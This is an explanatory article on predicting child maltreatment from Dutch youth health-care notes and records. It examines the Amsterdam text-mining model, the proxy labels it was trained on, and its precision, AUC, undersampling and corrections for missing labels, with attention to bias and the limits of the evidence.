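# Predicting child maltreatment from youth health-care records: validity, bias and the limits of clinicians' notes

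## Routine child health visits, suspicions of abuse and how a risk model is judged

Child maltreatment is the abuse or neglect of a person under 18, usually by a parent or someone in a parent's place. Much of it never reaches the authorities. In some countries doctors and nurses see nearly every young child at routine check-ups, and after each visit they type a few lines about the child and the home. Since 2015 researchers have trained computer models on such notes and other health records to identify children who may need a closer look. It is hard to tell how well the models do this, mostly because nobody has a list of the children who were actually maltreated.

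### What counts as maltreatment, and who counts it

Researchers commonly distinguish five kinds of maltreatment: physical abuse, sexual abuse, emotional abuse, neglect, and exposure to violence between parents. Some of these are broader than their names suggest. Emotional abuse can include a parent's lasting coldness, neglect can mean not getting a child medical care, and a child whose father smashes things in a quarrel counts as having witnessed domestic violence. *Leveraging AI to Investigate Child Maltreatment Text Narratives* (Lukmanjaya, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses a World Health Organization definition that includes treatment that could harm a child, even if it has not yet done so.

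Counts of maltreated children differ enormously depending on the source. Mathews, Pacella and colleagues (2023), in *The prevalence of child maltreatment in Australia*, interviewed 8,503 people aged 16 or over by telephone about particular events in their childhood. Of these, 32.0% reported physical abuse, 28.5% sexual abuse, 30.9% emotional abuse, 8.9% neglect and 39.6% exposure to domestic violence. Australian child protection agencies confirmed reports about 0.86% of minors a year. The survey figures cover a whole childhood rather than a single year, but even if no child were counted twice, eighteen years at the agencies' rate would add up to only about 15%.

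Part of the gap exists because a single "yes" was enough for the survey to count physical abuse, sexual abuse or domestic violence, however rarely it had happened. Another part may come from who responded, since only 14% of the eligible people whom interviewers reached completed the survey, though the researchers judged the resulting bias to be minor. Survey estimates also differ. Lukmanjaya and colleagues cite an Australian Bureau of Statistics figure for the same year of about one in seven for physical and sexual abuse combined.

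The Dutch figures show a similar gap. Alink, Prevoo and colleagues (2018), in *Samenvatting NPM-2017*, asked 785 professionals, including teachers, family doctors and staff of child health clinics, to fill in a form for every child they suspected was being maltreated during three months of 2017. Trained coders checked each suspicion against fixed definitions, and the researchers added the reports that had reached the official reporting centres. They estimated that 90,000 to 127,000 children were maltreated that year, or 26 to 37 per 1,000. The estimate covers only serious or chronic maltreatment, according to WODC (2018), the justice ministry's research centre, and its list of types does not name witnessing violence between parents.

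In an earlier round of the same study, the professionals' reports implied that 3.4% of Dutch children were maltreated, but Visscher, van Stel and Staal (2019) note in *Verbeterkansen voor preventie van kindermishandeling door jeugdartsen en jeugdverpleegkundigen* that five times as many teenagers reported it themselves. Teenagers using the word "maltreatment" loosely cannot explain the difference, because they only said which events had happened to them, and the researchers decided which of those events counted.

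Official records and people's later accounts of child maltreatment largely identify different cases. The meta-analysis *Subjective and objective experiences of childhood adversity* pooled studies that had both self-reports and court or child protection records for the same people. Agreement was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.16, where 0 means that two measures agree no more often than chance and 1 means that they always agree. A model could therefore reproduce one of these sources perfectly and still do badly against the other. According to *Contamination in Observational Research on Child Maltreatment*, no gold-standard measure exists yet, so researchers cannot check either source against one.

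### What a visit leaves on file

Dutch youth health care (*jeugdgezondheidszorg*, or JGZ) is a public service that provides preventive visits to nearly every child in the Netherlands. Its doctors and nurses have a legal duty to promote and protect the health of every young person. The public health organisation GGD Amsterdam runs the service in Amsterdam. A child has about 15 visits before turning four, according to *Using text mining and machine learning for detection of child abuse* (Amrit, Paauw and colleagues, 2016). Visits then become less frequent, and most of the country's youth health organisations have no standard appointment for much of primary school.

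At each visit, the doctor or nurse enters the child's height and weight, ticks boxes for certain findings, and types free text. Some services also work through a structured checklist of risks at home. In the Amsterdam files, the free text averages about 42 words per visit and is full of in-house abbreviations such as "P" for father. One note from a visit at four months records a nice child, a mother with chronic bronchitis, and the advice to wait until the fifth month before giving fruit. Other notes describe how the family is getting on and what the parents want. Staff write the notes as reminders for the next colleague who opens the file, not as evidence, and the notes vary with the writer and the team.

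### From unease to a finding

A nurse's unease about a family appears in the free text only if the nurse writes it down. The Amsterdam files also have a box for worries about the child's social environment, which staff are supposed to tick whenever they presume abuse. The service estimated that they do so in only 25% to 30% of such cases, so an empty box is weak evidence that nobody was worried. According to Amrit and colleagues, staff leave the box empty because they fear that a wrong conclusion will damage the parents' trust, or because they act on the suspicion without registering it. The eleven experts whom Visscher and colleagues interviewed also mentioned fear of complaints, fear of breaching medical confidentiality, and lack of time.

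What should happen next is a matter of law. The Ministerie van VWS (2025), in *Aanpak huiselijk geweld*, a letter from the Dutch health ministry to parliament, lists the five steps of the reporting code that professionals have had to follow since 2013:

1. Map the signals.
2. Consult a colleague or, if need be, Veilig Thuis ("Safe at Home"), the regional centre for advice and reports.
3. Talk to the family.
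4. Weigh how serious the situation is.
5. Decide whether to give or arrange help, and whether to report the case to Veilig Thuis.

Professional norms call for a report when violence is acute or structural, or when the professional cannot provide help. In other cases, a clinician can find the suspicion justified, arrange help and never file a report, so a database of reports will have no record of that child.

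Veilig Thuis has to assess every report it receives, and can then close the case, draw up a safety plan, refer the family to a care provider or investigate further. Few reports lead to an investigation. The responsible minister, Sterk (2026), told parliament that in 2025 the centres received 68,150 reports of child maltreatment and completed 4,405 investigations into suspected child maltreatment. They referred 490 cases, counting all forms of domestic violence, to the Child Protection Board, which can ask a court to step in. A safety plan or a referral to help also ends a case without an investigation, so the difference between 68,150 and 4,405 is not a count of false alarms. Sterk added that the figures cover households that somebody reported, and that nobody knows how many children are unsafe.

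American agencies publish the later steps in more detail. According to *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), Child Welfare Monitor's summary of the federal figures, child protection services received 4.365 million referrals in 2024, accepted 47.1% of them for a response and found 532,228 children to be victims. In *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024*, Finkelhor, Saito and Jones (2026) explain that a case is "substantiated" when the agency concludes that the maltreatment more likely than not occurred. They warn against comparing states, because each has its own definitions and investigates in its own way. They also note that reports have risen over the years while substantiated cases have fallen, so maltreatment appears to be rising or falling depending on which measure is used.

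The American total comes to 7.2 children per 1,000, according to *The Nation's Children* (2026), a fact sheet from the Child Welfare League of America. The Dutch estimate was roughly four to five times as high. The difference is weak evidence of which country treats its children worse, because the Dutch researchers counted suspected cases, while the American agencies counted cases in which they found maltreatment.

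This matters for prediction because a model learns from a recorded outcome, called a label. The label can be a ticked box, a report, an investigation, a substantiated finding or a child's removal from home. Each is a proxy label for maltreatment, since it also reflects what somebody noticed, dared to write down, had time to pursue or could prove. Using a later step, such as a substantiated finding, does not solve this problem. A finding rests on more evidence than a suspicion, but it leaves out children whose families got help quietly and children whom no one reported.

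### How a model learns from notes

The usual technique is supervised classification. Researchers give a program the files and labels of many children, and the program identifies which features of a file are associated with the label and how much weight to give each. The resulting model can then score a new child. Users choose a threshold, and the model flags every child who scores above it.

Text must first be converted to numbers. The simplest method, called bag of words, counts how often each word occurs in each file and ignores word order, so "mother worried, father calm" and "father worried, mother calm" come out identical. A refinement called tf-idf gives less weight to words that occur in nearly every file, such as "child". Bag of words is crude, but it can work tolerably well if certain words are much more common in the files of labelled children. Researchers can also add summary features,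 which describe a record's form rather than its content, such as the length of the notes or the number of consultations.

### Reading the scores

The share of children in a group who carry the label is the base rate. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of labelled children whom the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unlabelled children whom it flags. A clinician with a flag on the screen needs to know something else, namely how many flagged children carry the label. That is precision, also called positive predictive value, and it follows from the other three:

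precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

A New Zealand government study, *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children* (2014), scored children born in 2007 and examined what would have happened if officials had referred the 5% with the highest scores to a local team. Out of every 1,000 children, about 48 had a substantiated finding of maltreatment by age five. The model would have flagged 15 of those 48, a recall of 32%, and 35 of the other 952, a false positive rate of just under 4%. Precision is then 15 out of 50, or roughly 30%. There are more than two false positives for every correct flag, despite the low false positive rate, because children without a finding far outnumber those with one.

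Precision falls sharply when the label is rarer. If only 5 children in 1,000 had the label, the same recall and false positive rate would produce one or two correct flags and about 36 false ones, a precision of around 4%.

A referral counts as "false" here when the child does not have the outcome used as the label. If that label is changed from findings to notifications, meaning reports to the authorities, precision rises from 31% to 57% for the same referred children, because 57% of them would have had at least one notification by age five. Recall falls from 32% to 22%. The researchers say they cannot assess the true accuracy of their models because so much abuse goes undetected.

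Two further measures, the AUC and calibration, use the scores directly and need no threshold. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen labelled child a higher score than a randomly chosen unlabelled one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is convenient for comparing models, but it ignores the base rate, so a model with a high AUC can still be wrong about most of the children it flags. Calibration is how closely the stated risk matches what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 of the children given a 30% risk turn out to carry the label. A model may rank children well and still overstate everybody's risk, which matters a good deal if someone takes the percentage at face value.

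### The New Zealand model of 2013

Researchers proposed expert systems for child protection agencies as early as the 1980s. Later work repeatedly cited a New Zealand model described in *Children in the Public Benefit System at Risk of Maltreatment* (Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues, 2013). The study linked welfare benefit records to child protection records for 57,986 children whose families had received benefits at some point between the start of the pregnancy and the child's second birthday. The model predicted whether a child would have a substantiated report of maltreatment by age five, as 13.3% did. It used 132 of the 224 variables considered, including the caregiver's age, time spent on benefits, a partner's criminal record and earlier findings about other children in the family. The researchers wanted the score to trigger an offer of help before any maltreatment happened.

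The model's AUC was 0.76. In the highest-scoring tenth of cases, 47.8% of the children later had a substantiated report, compared with 1.7% in the lowest-scoring tenth. These percentages may slightly overstate the model's performance because they come from the full data set, including the 70% the researchers used to fit the model. The top tenth contained only 24.7% of the children who later had a substantiated report, so acting on that group alone would have missed about three-quarters of them.

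Vaithianathan and colleagues compared their model's accuracy to that of mammography. The comparison is fair as far as the AUC goes, but a biopsy can show whether a suspicious mammogram was right, and child protection has no equivalent test. The model also relied heavily on families' past contact with agencies to predict their future contact. The government's follow-up study found the same pattern. Earlier contact with protection services and time on benefits were among the strongest predictors. Families on benefits made up 92% of the study's highest-scoring group but 79% of the children with known maltreatment. The researchers advised against using such a tool as the only route to referral.

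Benefit and protection records also leave out what the paediatrician knows. Amrit and colleagues, who went on to build the Amsterdam model, raised this objection to predictions from structured data. They turned to clinicians' free-text notes, hoping to find impressions that the form has no box for.

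## The Amsterdam model: data, notes and results

The Amsterdam model began as Tim Paauw's master's thesis at the University of Twente, *Analysis of unstructured data at GGD* (Paauw, 2015), written for GGD Amsterdam and Big Fellows in Utrecht. Paauw tried to use clinicians' notes to address two problems that the youth health service wants to prevent, obesity and abuse. For obesity, the aim was to predict whether a child would later become obese. For abuse, which staff often leave unregistered, the aim was to estimate the chance that a child was already being abused. The notes were usable for detecting presumed abuse, but structured data gave better results for obesity, so Paauw continued with abuse alone. "Prediction" in this project therefore means working out from a child's file whether staff had marked the child for presumed abuse, rather than forecasting future abuse.

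Paauw then wrote up the work with Chintan Amrit, Robin Aly and Miha Lavric. Their preprint dates from November 2016, and the journal *Expert Systems with Applications* published the article a year later under a new title, *Identifying child abuse through text mining and machine learning* (Amrit, Paauw and colleagues, 2017). *Harnessing Machine Learning in Tackling Domestic Violence* (Hui, Constantino and Lee, 2023) summarises the journal version, and its summary matches the preprint on the kind of notes, the three algorithms and the plan to connect the model to clinicians' software. Only three of the 22 studies in that review dealt with child abuse, and the other two used child welfare agencies' summaries and Facebook posts. The preprint contains the detailed scores for Amsterdam.

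### One birth year in Amsterdam

Amrit and colleagues obtained the files of 13,170 children born in the Amsterdam region in 2010, covering their first four years. They used a whole birth year so that nobody would choose which children to include. They chose 2010 because the youth health-care service's record system, Kidos, and its way of working were already well established. The service removed identifying details from the structured data and gave each child a code, which it could still trace back to the child.

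The files cover 195,188 visits, and the average child's notes over four years total roughly 600 words. Staff type into four fields at each visit, with most of the text going in the field for conclusions. The model has to detect signs of abuse among thousands of routine remarks, such as one about bronchitis and fruit.

The label came from the box for worries about the social environment, called "Findings ZSL" in the data after the Dutch *Zorgen Sociaal Leefmilieu*. Staff had ticked it for 628 children. Amrit and colleagues also found 29 children whose box was empty even though the service knew what kind of abuse was involved. They added these children by hand, which brought the total to 657, or 5.0% of the birth year.

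A child counts as "presumed abused" if a professional ticked the box at any visit in the four years. The label is the same whether the tick came at three months or just before the fourth birthday, and whether the suspicion was of neglect or violence. Around 500 professionals made these judgements. The service estimates that they left the box empty in most of the cases where they should have ticked it, so the other 12,513 children include some who should have had the label.

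A separate field, "Attention", marks children who need extra attention for any reason. Staff had set it for 2,459 children, almost one in five.

### From shorthand to word weights

In the original Dutch, that sample note reads "prima kind, m chron bronchitis advies begin fruit pas met 5 mnd". A program that counts words would treat "m" as unrelated to *moeder* ("mother") in someone else's notes. Amrit and colleagues therefore searched the text for very short strings without vowels, sorted them by frequency, and gave the list to the service's medical staff with an example sentence for each. Staff explained the abbreviations, such as "ZH" for *ziekenhuis* ("hospital"), and a script replaced them throughout. The search rule would catch "m" in the sample note but miss "chron", which is too long and contains a vowel.

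The researchers then deleted dates, times and any remaining numbers, because these varied constantly and did not help identify abuse. This step would remove "5 mnd" (five months) from the sample note.

Amrit and colleagues next removed stop words, which are words so common that they carry little meaning, using a standard Dutch list. They kept two words on that list, *niet* ("not") and *geen* ("no" or "none"), so that "not good" would not become "good". This only helps if the program also counts pairs of neighbouring words, because a plain bag of words ignores word order. The researchers prepared the text so that they could count such pairs, but they do not report whether their best models used them.

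The last cleaning step was stemming, which reduces words to a common root so that different forms of a word count together. It worked imperfectly, as *groeit* ("grows") and *gegroeid* ("grown") still appear as separate entries in the word lists that Amrit and colleagues published.

The researchers joined all of a child's notes into one text and turned the words into numbers. They tried several ways of doing this, from simply recording whether a word occurs to two elaborate weighting schemes called Delta TF-IDF and BM25. Ordinary tf-idf did best in the strongest models. In its basic form it works like this:

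weight of a word in a file = count of the word in that file × log(number of files / number of files containing the word)

A word that occurs in every file gets a weight of zero, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. With natural logarithms, a word found in one file in a hundred gets about 4.6 each time it occurs. Amrit and colleagues used a version that also adjusts for the length of the text, so that long files do not get larger values just because they contain more words.

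Before training anything on the label, the researchers had a program sort the children into ten groups with similar vocabulary. The groups were about moving house, missed appointments, physiotherapy, learning Dutch, sleep and speech problems, and three of them differed mainly in whether the notes were about a boy or a girl. None was about abuse, which is unsurprising given that staff had marked only one child in twenty. A model therefore needs the label to find the relevant words. The researchers also drew word clouds for particular groups of children and discussed them with staff. They call some of the distinctive terms obvious and others interesting, but they do not list the words that set the labelled children apart.

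### Note length and number of visits

Amrit and colleagues reasoned that clinicians write more about a child with problems, so they tested whether labelled and unlabelled children differed in the average length of their notes, and also in the number of visits. They ran each comparison separately for each year of age with a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the children by note length or number of visits and checks whether one group ranks higher than chance would explain.

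All eight comparisons showed a difference. For note length, the p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were really none) ranged from about 10⁻³⁴ to 10⁻⁴⁵. For the number of visits, they ranged from about 10⁻²⁵ in the first year to 10⁻⁷¹ in the third. These values rule out chance, but they are a poor guide to the size of the differences, because with thousands of children even a modest difference gives a tiny p-value.

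The gap in average note length between the two groups grew as the children got older. The researchers had expected this, because all the children who would be marked had been marked by the end of the fourth year, but only about a quarter of them, by the researchers' estimate, had been marked by the end of the first. Even in the first year, though, the two groups' notes differed in length. Longer notes and extra visits can also be a clinician's response to a suspicion, in which case they are leakage.

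It would be natural to assume that both features went into the model. Amrit and colleagues list the extra features that passed their statistical test when added to the words, and there are only two:

- the average number of characters per visit
- the clinic that the child visited most often, which they converted into 142 yes-or-no columns

Three others failed: the child's gender, the number of relatives of each type, and lexical diversity (how varied a text's vocabulary is). The number of visits is not on either list or among the structured features described below, even though it produced the smallest p-value. Amrit and colleagues showed that labelled and unlabelled children differ in how often they visit, but there is no evidence in the preprint that any of the final models used visit frequency.

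The result reported for the "text" models may also partly reflect features other than the words, such as note length and clinic. The researchers write that adding such features improved performance, but they give no scores with and without them.

### What was on the form

To find out whether the notes were worth the trouble, Amrit and colleagues built a second model from structured data. The service's liaison officer for child abuse supplied the variables, and the researchers kept those that were statistically associated with the label. They included:

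- the most-visited clinic
- the countries of birth of the child and both parents
- the mother's age
- the average length of the notes
- findings about toileting, dental care and overweight
- the outcome of Samen Starten ("Starting Together"), a structured conversation with parents about the family's circumstances
- contacts under Triple P, a parenting programme
- assessments of "burden vs. carrying" for the family, the child, the parents and their surroundings
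- care received, both in general and from the GGD

"Burden vs. carrying" is probably a translation of *draaglast-draagkracht*, the balance between what a family has to bear and what it can bear. JGZ-richtlijnen's *BDS registratie protocol richtlijn Psychosociale problemen* (2017), a later recording guide for youth health care, explains how staff fill in a field of that name. If a family has two or more risk factors, the professional and the parents weigh them against the protective factors, and the professional records whether the balance is favourable, even or unfavourable. NCJ's *BDSi* (2024), the national specification for youth health records, still has headings for this balance and for care received.

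The structured data therefore contain much more than demographics. A nurse who worries about a family can tick "unfavourable" or arrange help, and the form records either one without any free text. Clinic and country of birth raise a different problem, since they may partly reflect which families staff tend to suspect. Some countries of birth were significantly associated with the label, which Amrit and colleagues attribute mainly to the small number of children from each country.

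The researchers measured the strength of each association with a chi-squared statistic. General care received scored 403, the Samen Starten outcome 296, dental care 5 and average note length 10,373. The score for note length almost certainly overstates the strength of its association. In an ordinary chi-squared table for 13,170 children and a yes-or-no label, the statistic cannot exceed 13,170, so a value above 10,000 would mean that note length predicts the label almost perfectly. Yet removing note length from the structured model reduced performance only marginally. The score is probably so high because the researchers' software added up raw values, which gives a feature measured in hundreds of characters a far larger score than one measured in single digits.

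### Training on 325 against 325

Amrit and colleagues first trained on the natural mix of about twenty unlabelled children to each labelled one. They report that this gave much worse results, so they switched to random undersampling, which discards most of the larger group. Each training set contained 325 labelled children, about half of those available, and 325 unlabelled children drawn at random.

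They tested on the remaining 332 labelled children and restored the ratio of about 20 to 1. This was sensible, because a test on equal numbers would have made precision look far better than it would be in a clinic. They repeated the random draw and averaged the results, using ten rounds for their benchmark.

Later research suggests that the Amsterdam researchers may not have needed to discard so much data. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients, with and without such balancing. Undersampling lowered the AUC by 0.004, which was not statistically significant, but predicted risks matched actual risks less closely. They also point out that moving the threshold can often catch as many cases as balancing does. The threshold could explain the poor early results in Amsterdam. With a base rate of 5%,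 few children reach a predicted risk of 50%, so a model that flags only children above 50% will miss nearly every case, however well it ranks them. However, none of the ten data sets consisted of notes, and balancing may have a different effect on data with thousands of words and a few hundred cases.

Balanced training also changes what a score means. A model trained on equal numbers learns from a world in which half of all children carry the label. To get back to Amsterdam, one multiplies the odds by the real ratio of labelled to unlabelled children:

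real odds = odds according to the model × (657 / 12,513)

If the model is well calibrated for the balanced group, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real risk of 5%, a score of 0.8 to about 17% and a score of 0.9 to about 32%. With the usual default threshold of 0.5, the model flags every child whose estimated risk is above average. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that this type of correction repairs undersampled models, though the damage it has to repair grows steeply as the label becomes rarer. Amrit and colleagues report neither a correction nor any measure of calibration, so nobody should read their model's scores as percentages.

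### A hundred common words and three algorithms

The researchers began with a simple benchmark that used only counts of the 100 most common words left after cleaning. Its AUC was already 0.874. In a typical run, it flagged 276 of the 332 labelled children. It also flagged 1,439 of the 6,968 unlabelled children, about five for every labelled child flagged.

Those totals are not quite consistent with the rest of the preprint. The researchers say they tested on half of the unlabelled children left over after training, which would be about 6,100. Elsewhere they put the number of unlabelled children at 13,137, although 13,170 minus 657 is 12,513. The ratio in the test is still about 21 to 1, close to the intended one, so the slip should make little difference to the scores.

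Amrit and colleagues then compared three algorithms that were standard for text at the time. They left out neural networks, which they considered slow to run and not consistently better than simpler methods.

**Naive Bayes** works out how much more often each word occurs in labelled than in unlabelled files, and multiplies these ratios. It is "naive" because it treats words as independent evidence, even when they nearly always appear together. It did worst, with an AUC of 0.779, or 0.817 after the researchers preselected the words most associated with the label. One version that used 10,000 tf-idf weights had a recall of 0.938 but an accuracy (the share of all children classified correctly) of only 0.303, which implies that it flagged more than 70% of the unlabelled children. Another version had an accuracy of 0.919 but flagged only 61% of the labelled children. High accuracy is easy to achieve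 here because a model that flags nobody is right about 95% of the time.

A random forest builds many decision trees, each from a random part of the data, and averages their predictions. Each tree splits the children by one feature after another, for example by whether the weight of a given word exceeds a threshold. With 200 preselected words, the forest reached an AUC of 0.903. Using more words brought no clear benefit.

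**A support vector machine** treats each file as a point in a space with one dimension per word, and finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. With a straight boundary, it scores each file by a weighted sum of its words. This version gave the best result for text, an AUC of 0.906 with 1,000 words. Curved boundaries did not help.

All this tuning raised the AUC only from 0.874 to 0.906.

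### How much the notes add

Amrit and colleagues then compared the notes with the structured data. They trained a random forest on the structured data alone, and combined the two sources in two ways. The "combined" model used words and structured features together. The "ensemble" averaged the scores of two random forests, one trained on each source.

| Model | AUC | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
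|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 common words (benchmark) | 0.874 | 0.784 | 0.162 | 0.805 |
| Text alone, support vector machine | 0.906 | 0.825 | 0.21–0.23 | 0.843 |
| Structured data alone | 0.892 | 0.817 | 0.185 | 0.828 |
| Combined | 0.909 | 0.844 | 0.200 | 0.839 |
| Ensemble | 0.914 | 0.870 | 0.187 | 0.822 |

The precision reported for the text model is a range across several settings. The best setting's recall and accuracy imply a precision of about 0.20, so the text model was not noticeably more precise than the combined model.

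The ensemble scored highest on AUC and recall, and the researchers chose it for the warning system they built for the service. In a test group like the one above, it would flag about 289 of the 332 labelled children and miss 43, and it would also flag roughly 1,260 of the 6,968 unlabelled children. In total, it would flag about one child in five, and fewer than one in five of the flagged children would carry the label. It is unclear how many of the others would be false alarms, because staff often left the box empty.

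A model using only the structured data comes close to this. It would flag about 271 of the labelled children and just under 1,200 of the unlabelled ones. Adding the notes therefore finds about 18 more labelled children but also flags about 60 more unlabelled ones. These extra flags are right about as often as the rest, so the notes help the model catch a few more children but don't make its flags more reliable. They raise the AUC by 0.022, which means the model ranks about two more pairs in every hundred correctly.

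Even that gain is uncertain. With 332 labelled children in a test group, an AUC around 0.9 has a margin of error of about ±0.02, by a standard approximation. Models tested on the same children can be compared more precisely, but Amrit and colleagues report no margins of error and no significance tests for the differences. They also seem to have chosen the best settings by their scores on the test children, which tends to inflate the top score slightly. The models that scored 0.903, 0.906 and 0.909 could easily rank differently in another city, or in Amsterdam a year later.

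One can also read the same table in favour of the notes, since text alone did at least as well as a form with dozens of fields. A service with poor structured records might therefore be able to rely on the notes it already has. *The added value of text from Dutch general practitioner notes* (2023) found that combining text with structured data improved predictions in family practice, though the size of the improvement may depend on the outcome being predicted.

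Much of what clinicians noticed in Amsterdam seems to have reached the form as well, which is rather discouraging given the original hope that the notes would hold impressions for which the form has no box. This fits with another Dutch study, *Early assessment of the risk of child abuse in well-child care*, in which the total score from a structured family assessment predicted later child welfare involvement with an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the clinicians' own estimate of the risk. Those AUCs are far below Amsterdam's, but the task was harder because the outcome was still in the future, whereas the Amsterdam outcome was recorded in the same file.

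A cleaner comparison would be between a model that uses only the words in the notes and one that uses only facts from the form, such as the mother's age, without any of the clinicians' own assessments. Amrit and colleagues did not run it. If the notes contain something that staff record nowhere else, it should show up as a difference in performance between those two models.

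## What the Amsterdam figures do and do not show

The Amsterdam scores all measure how well a model predicts whether staff ticked a box for suspected maltreatment. The youth health service estimates that staff left the box empty for most of the children who should have had a tick. Some of the model's "false" positives are therefore cases that a doctor or nurse did suspect, which makes the model look worse than it is. Staff also kept writing in a child's file after ticking the box. These later notes may mention the suspicion itself, which would make the model look better than it is. The project's published figures allow a rough estimate of the first effect but are little help in estimating the second.

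### How many ticks are missing

The service estimated that the 657 labelled children were only 25% to 30% of those who should have carried the label. If that is right, the total is 2,190 to 2,628 children, or 17% to 20% of the birth year. Roughly one in eight to one in six of the 12,513 unlabelled children (1,533 to 1,971) should then have been labelled.

The estimate is uncertain. Amrit and colleagues do not explain how the service arrived at it, and elsewhere they write that three or four children are wrongly labelled for every one labelled correctly. That ratio would put the total at 2,628 to 3,285 children, up to a quarter of the birth year.

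Even 17% to 20% is high compared with the national estimate of 26 to 37 maltreated children per 1,000 a year. Over four years, that rate would add up to 10% to 15% of children if none were counted twice. Both figures can be right, since the national researchers counted only serious or chronic maltreatment, while the Amsterdam box is for any presumption of abuse. But staff marked only 2,459 children as needing extra attention for any reason. If 17% to 20% is correct, they should have registered presumed abuse for about that many children.

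The service attributed the empty boxes to fear of losing the parents' trust and to clinicians acting without registering the suspicion. That fear is common across the profession. In *Praktijkvariatie binnen de JGZ in preventie van kindermishandeling*, Visscher, van Stel and Staal (2020) asked 1,104 youth health doctors and nurses from 29 Dutch organisations what they feared when raising concerns with parents or taking further steps. The most common fear was harming the bond of trust, which 81% reported and 46% felt strongly. Respondents also feared being wrong or doing damage (78%) and facing an angry or violent parent (72%). Only 6% found it easy to talk about child maltreatment.

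The survey suggests that a label depends partly on who sees the child. On a scale of involvement in preventing maltreatment, a respondent near the top scored about four times as high as one near the bottom. Differences between organisations explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in scores. However, the survey had no questions about ticking boxes, and about 60% of the people who received it did not respond.

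### Learning from ticked and unticked files

Machine-learning researchers call this situation positive-unlabelled learning. Some positive cases are labelled, and the rest of the data is a mixture of negatives and unlabelled positives. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give medical records as an example. A record lists diagnosed diseases, but a patient without a diagnosis of diabetes may still have it. In Amsterdam, a "positive" is a child for whom staff should have registered a presumption of abuse, which is not the same as an abused child.

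A model trained on such data can still be useful under one condition, as Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed. Every positive case must have the same chance of receiving the label, whatever else is in its file. They call this "selected completely at random". If that chance is c, the labelling rate, then

chance that a child carries the label = chance that the child is positive × c

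because only positives can receive the label, and a fraction c of them do. Dividing both sides by c gives

chance that a child is positive = chance that the child carries the label / c

Dividing every child's chance by the same number does not change the order of the children, so a model trained on the incomplete label can rank them as well as one trained on the complete label. In an artificial example, Elkan and Noto hid 80% of the positive labels and then applied the correction. The resulting boundary between the groups was much the same as that of a model trained on all the labels, at least where there were many data points.

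The same reasoning gives a corrected precision for Amsterdam. Of the children whom the ensemble flagged, 18.7% carried the label. If staff had ticked the box for a random 25% to 30% of the positives, then

true precision = 0.187 / 0.30 to 0.187 / 0.25 = 62% to 75%

Recall would stay at 87%, because the labelled children would be a representative sample of all the positives. The model would be right about roughly two in three of the children it flags, although it would appear to be right about only one in five.

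Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derived similar corrections for other measures. They need the share of unlabelled children who are really positive, written α, which is 0.12 to 0.16 here:

true false positive rate = (observed rate − α × recall) / (1 − α)

true AUC = (observed AUC − α/2) / (1 − α)

The false positive rate falls from 18% to between 5% and 9%, and the AUC rises from 0.914 to between 0.97 and 0.99.

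Amrit and colleagues made a version of this argument without the formulas. They expected low precision because of the missing labels, so they did not treat it as critical in judging the model. This reasoning is sound but limited, because it could equally be used to excuse low precision in a bad model.

An AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 is also implausibly high, because a model trained on 650 files of hurried notes would have to separate the two groups almost perfectly. If ticks were missing at random, even a perfect model could reach only about 0.92 to 0.94 against this label, since it would not rank labelled children above equally positive children whose box was empty. The ensemble's 0.914 is close to that maximum. It seems more likely that the ticks are not missing at random.

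### Why the missing ticks are not random

A nurse who leaves the box empty, and so the child unlabelled, to protect the parents' trust probably does so more often in ambiguous cases than when a child has an injury that nobody can explain. Bekker and Davis describe this pattern, in which positive cases that look like negatives are less likely to be labelled, and note that diseases with few symptoms are harder to diagnose. If labelling follows this pattern exactly, the ranking of cases stays the same, but the scores can no longer all be divided by the same labelling rate.

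It also matters whether the reason for an empty box is in the data. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) separates labelling that depends only on recorded features from labelling that, even among cases with the same recorded features, depends on how likely a case is to be positive. If one clinic ticks the box more often than another, researchers can allow for the difference because they know which clinic each child visits. But they cannot allow for a father's threatening manner if the nurse neither ticked the box nor wrote it down.

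The service's other reason could have the opposite effect. A doctor who has already arranged help in an obvious case may see no point in ticking a box, so some of the clearest cases could be unlabelled.

The published results suggest that staff labelled the obvious cases more often. If staff had ticked the box for a random 25% to 30% of the positive children, even a model that flagged only positive children could not have a precision above 25% to 30% against that label, except by chance. One of the naive Bayes models reached that limit. Its accuracy of 0.919 and recall of 0.61 imply that it flagged about 204 labelled and 466 unlabelled test children, a precision of 30%. Dividing this by the labelling rate gives a "true" precision of 101% to 122%, which is impossible. Either staff tick the box more often than the service thought, or they tick it more often for the children who are easiest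 for models to identify.

The corrected precision therefore depends on how often staff ticked the box for the positive children the model flagged, and nobody knows that rate. The table shows what the ensemble's results would mean at different rates, assuming that staff ticked the box for 25% to 30% of positives overall.

| Share of flagged positives whom staff had ticked | True precision | True recall |
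|---|---|---|
| 25–30% (random labelling) | 62–75% | 87% |
| 40% | 47% | 54–65% |
| 50% | 37% | 44–52% |
| 75% | 25% | 29–35% |

The observed precision of 18.7% is too low if any labels are missing and none are wrong. The observed recall of 87% may well be too high, because it covers only the children whom staff were willing to register. If staff had registered only half of the maltreated children the model flagged, a little more than a third of the flagged children would be maltreated, and the model would find only about half of all maltreated children.

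*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) has since proposed a fairly quick statistical test of whether labelling is random in this sense. Anyone with access to the Amsterdam files could apply it.

### What a score of 0.9 would mean

The scores need a separate correction because balanced training inflates them. A score of 0.9 corresponds to a risk of 32% after adjusting for the real ratio of labelled to unlabelled children.

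Andersen and colleagues found the same inflation in a data set with a similar base rate, a survey of 45,431 American adults, 4.0% of whom had undiagnosed diabetes. One of their models had an AUC of 0.84 with and without undersampling, but after undersampling its predicted odds were about 33 times too high. The change in the ratio of cases to non-cases accounts for a factor of 24, so correcting for that alone would have left the predicted risks somewhat too high.

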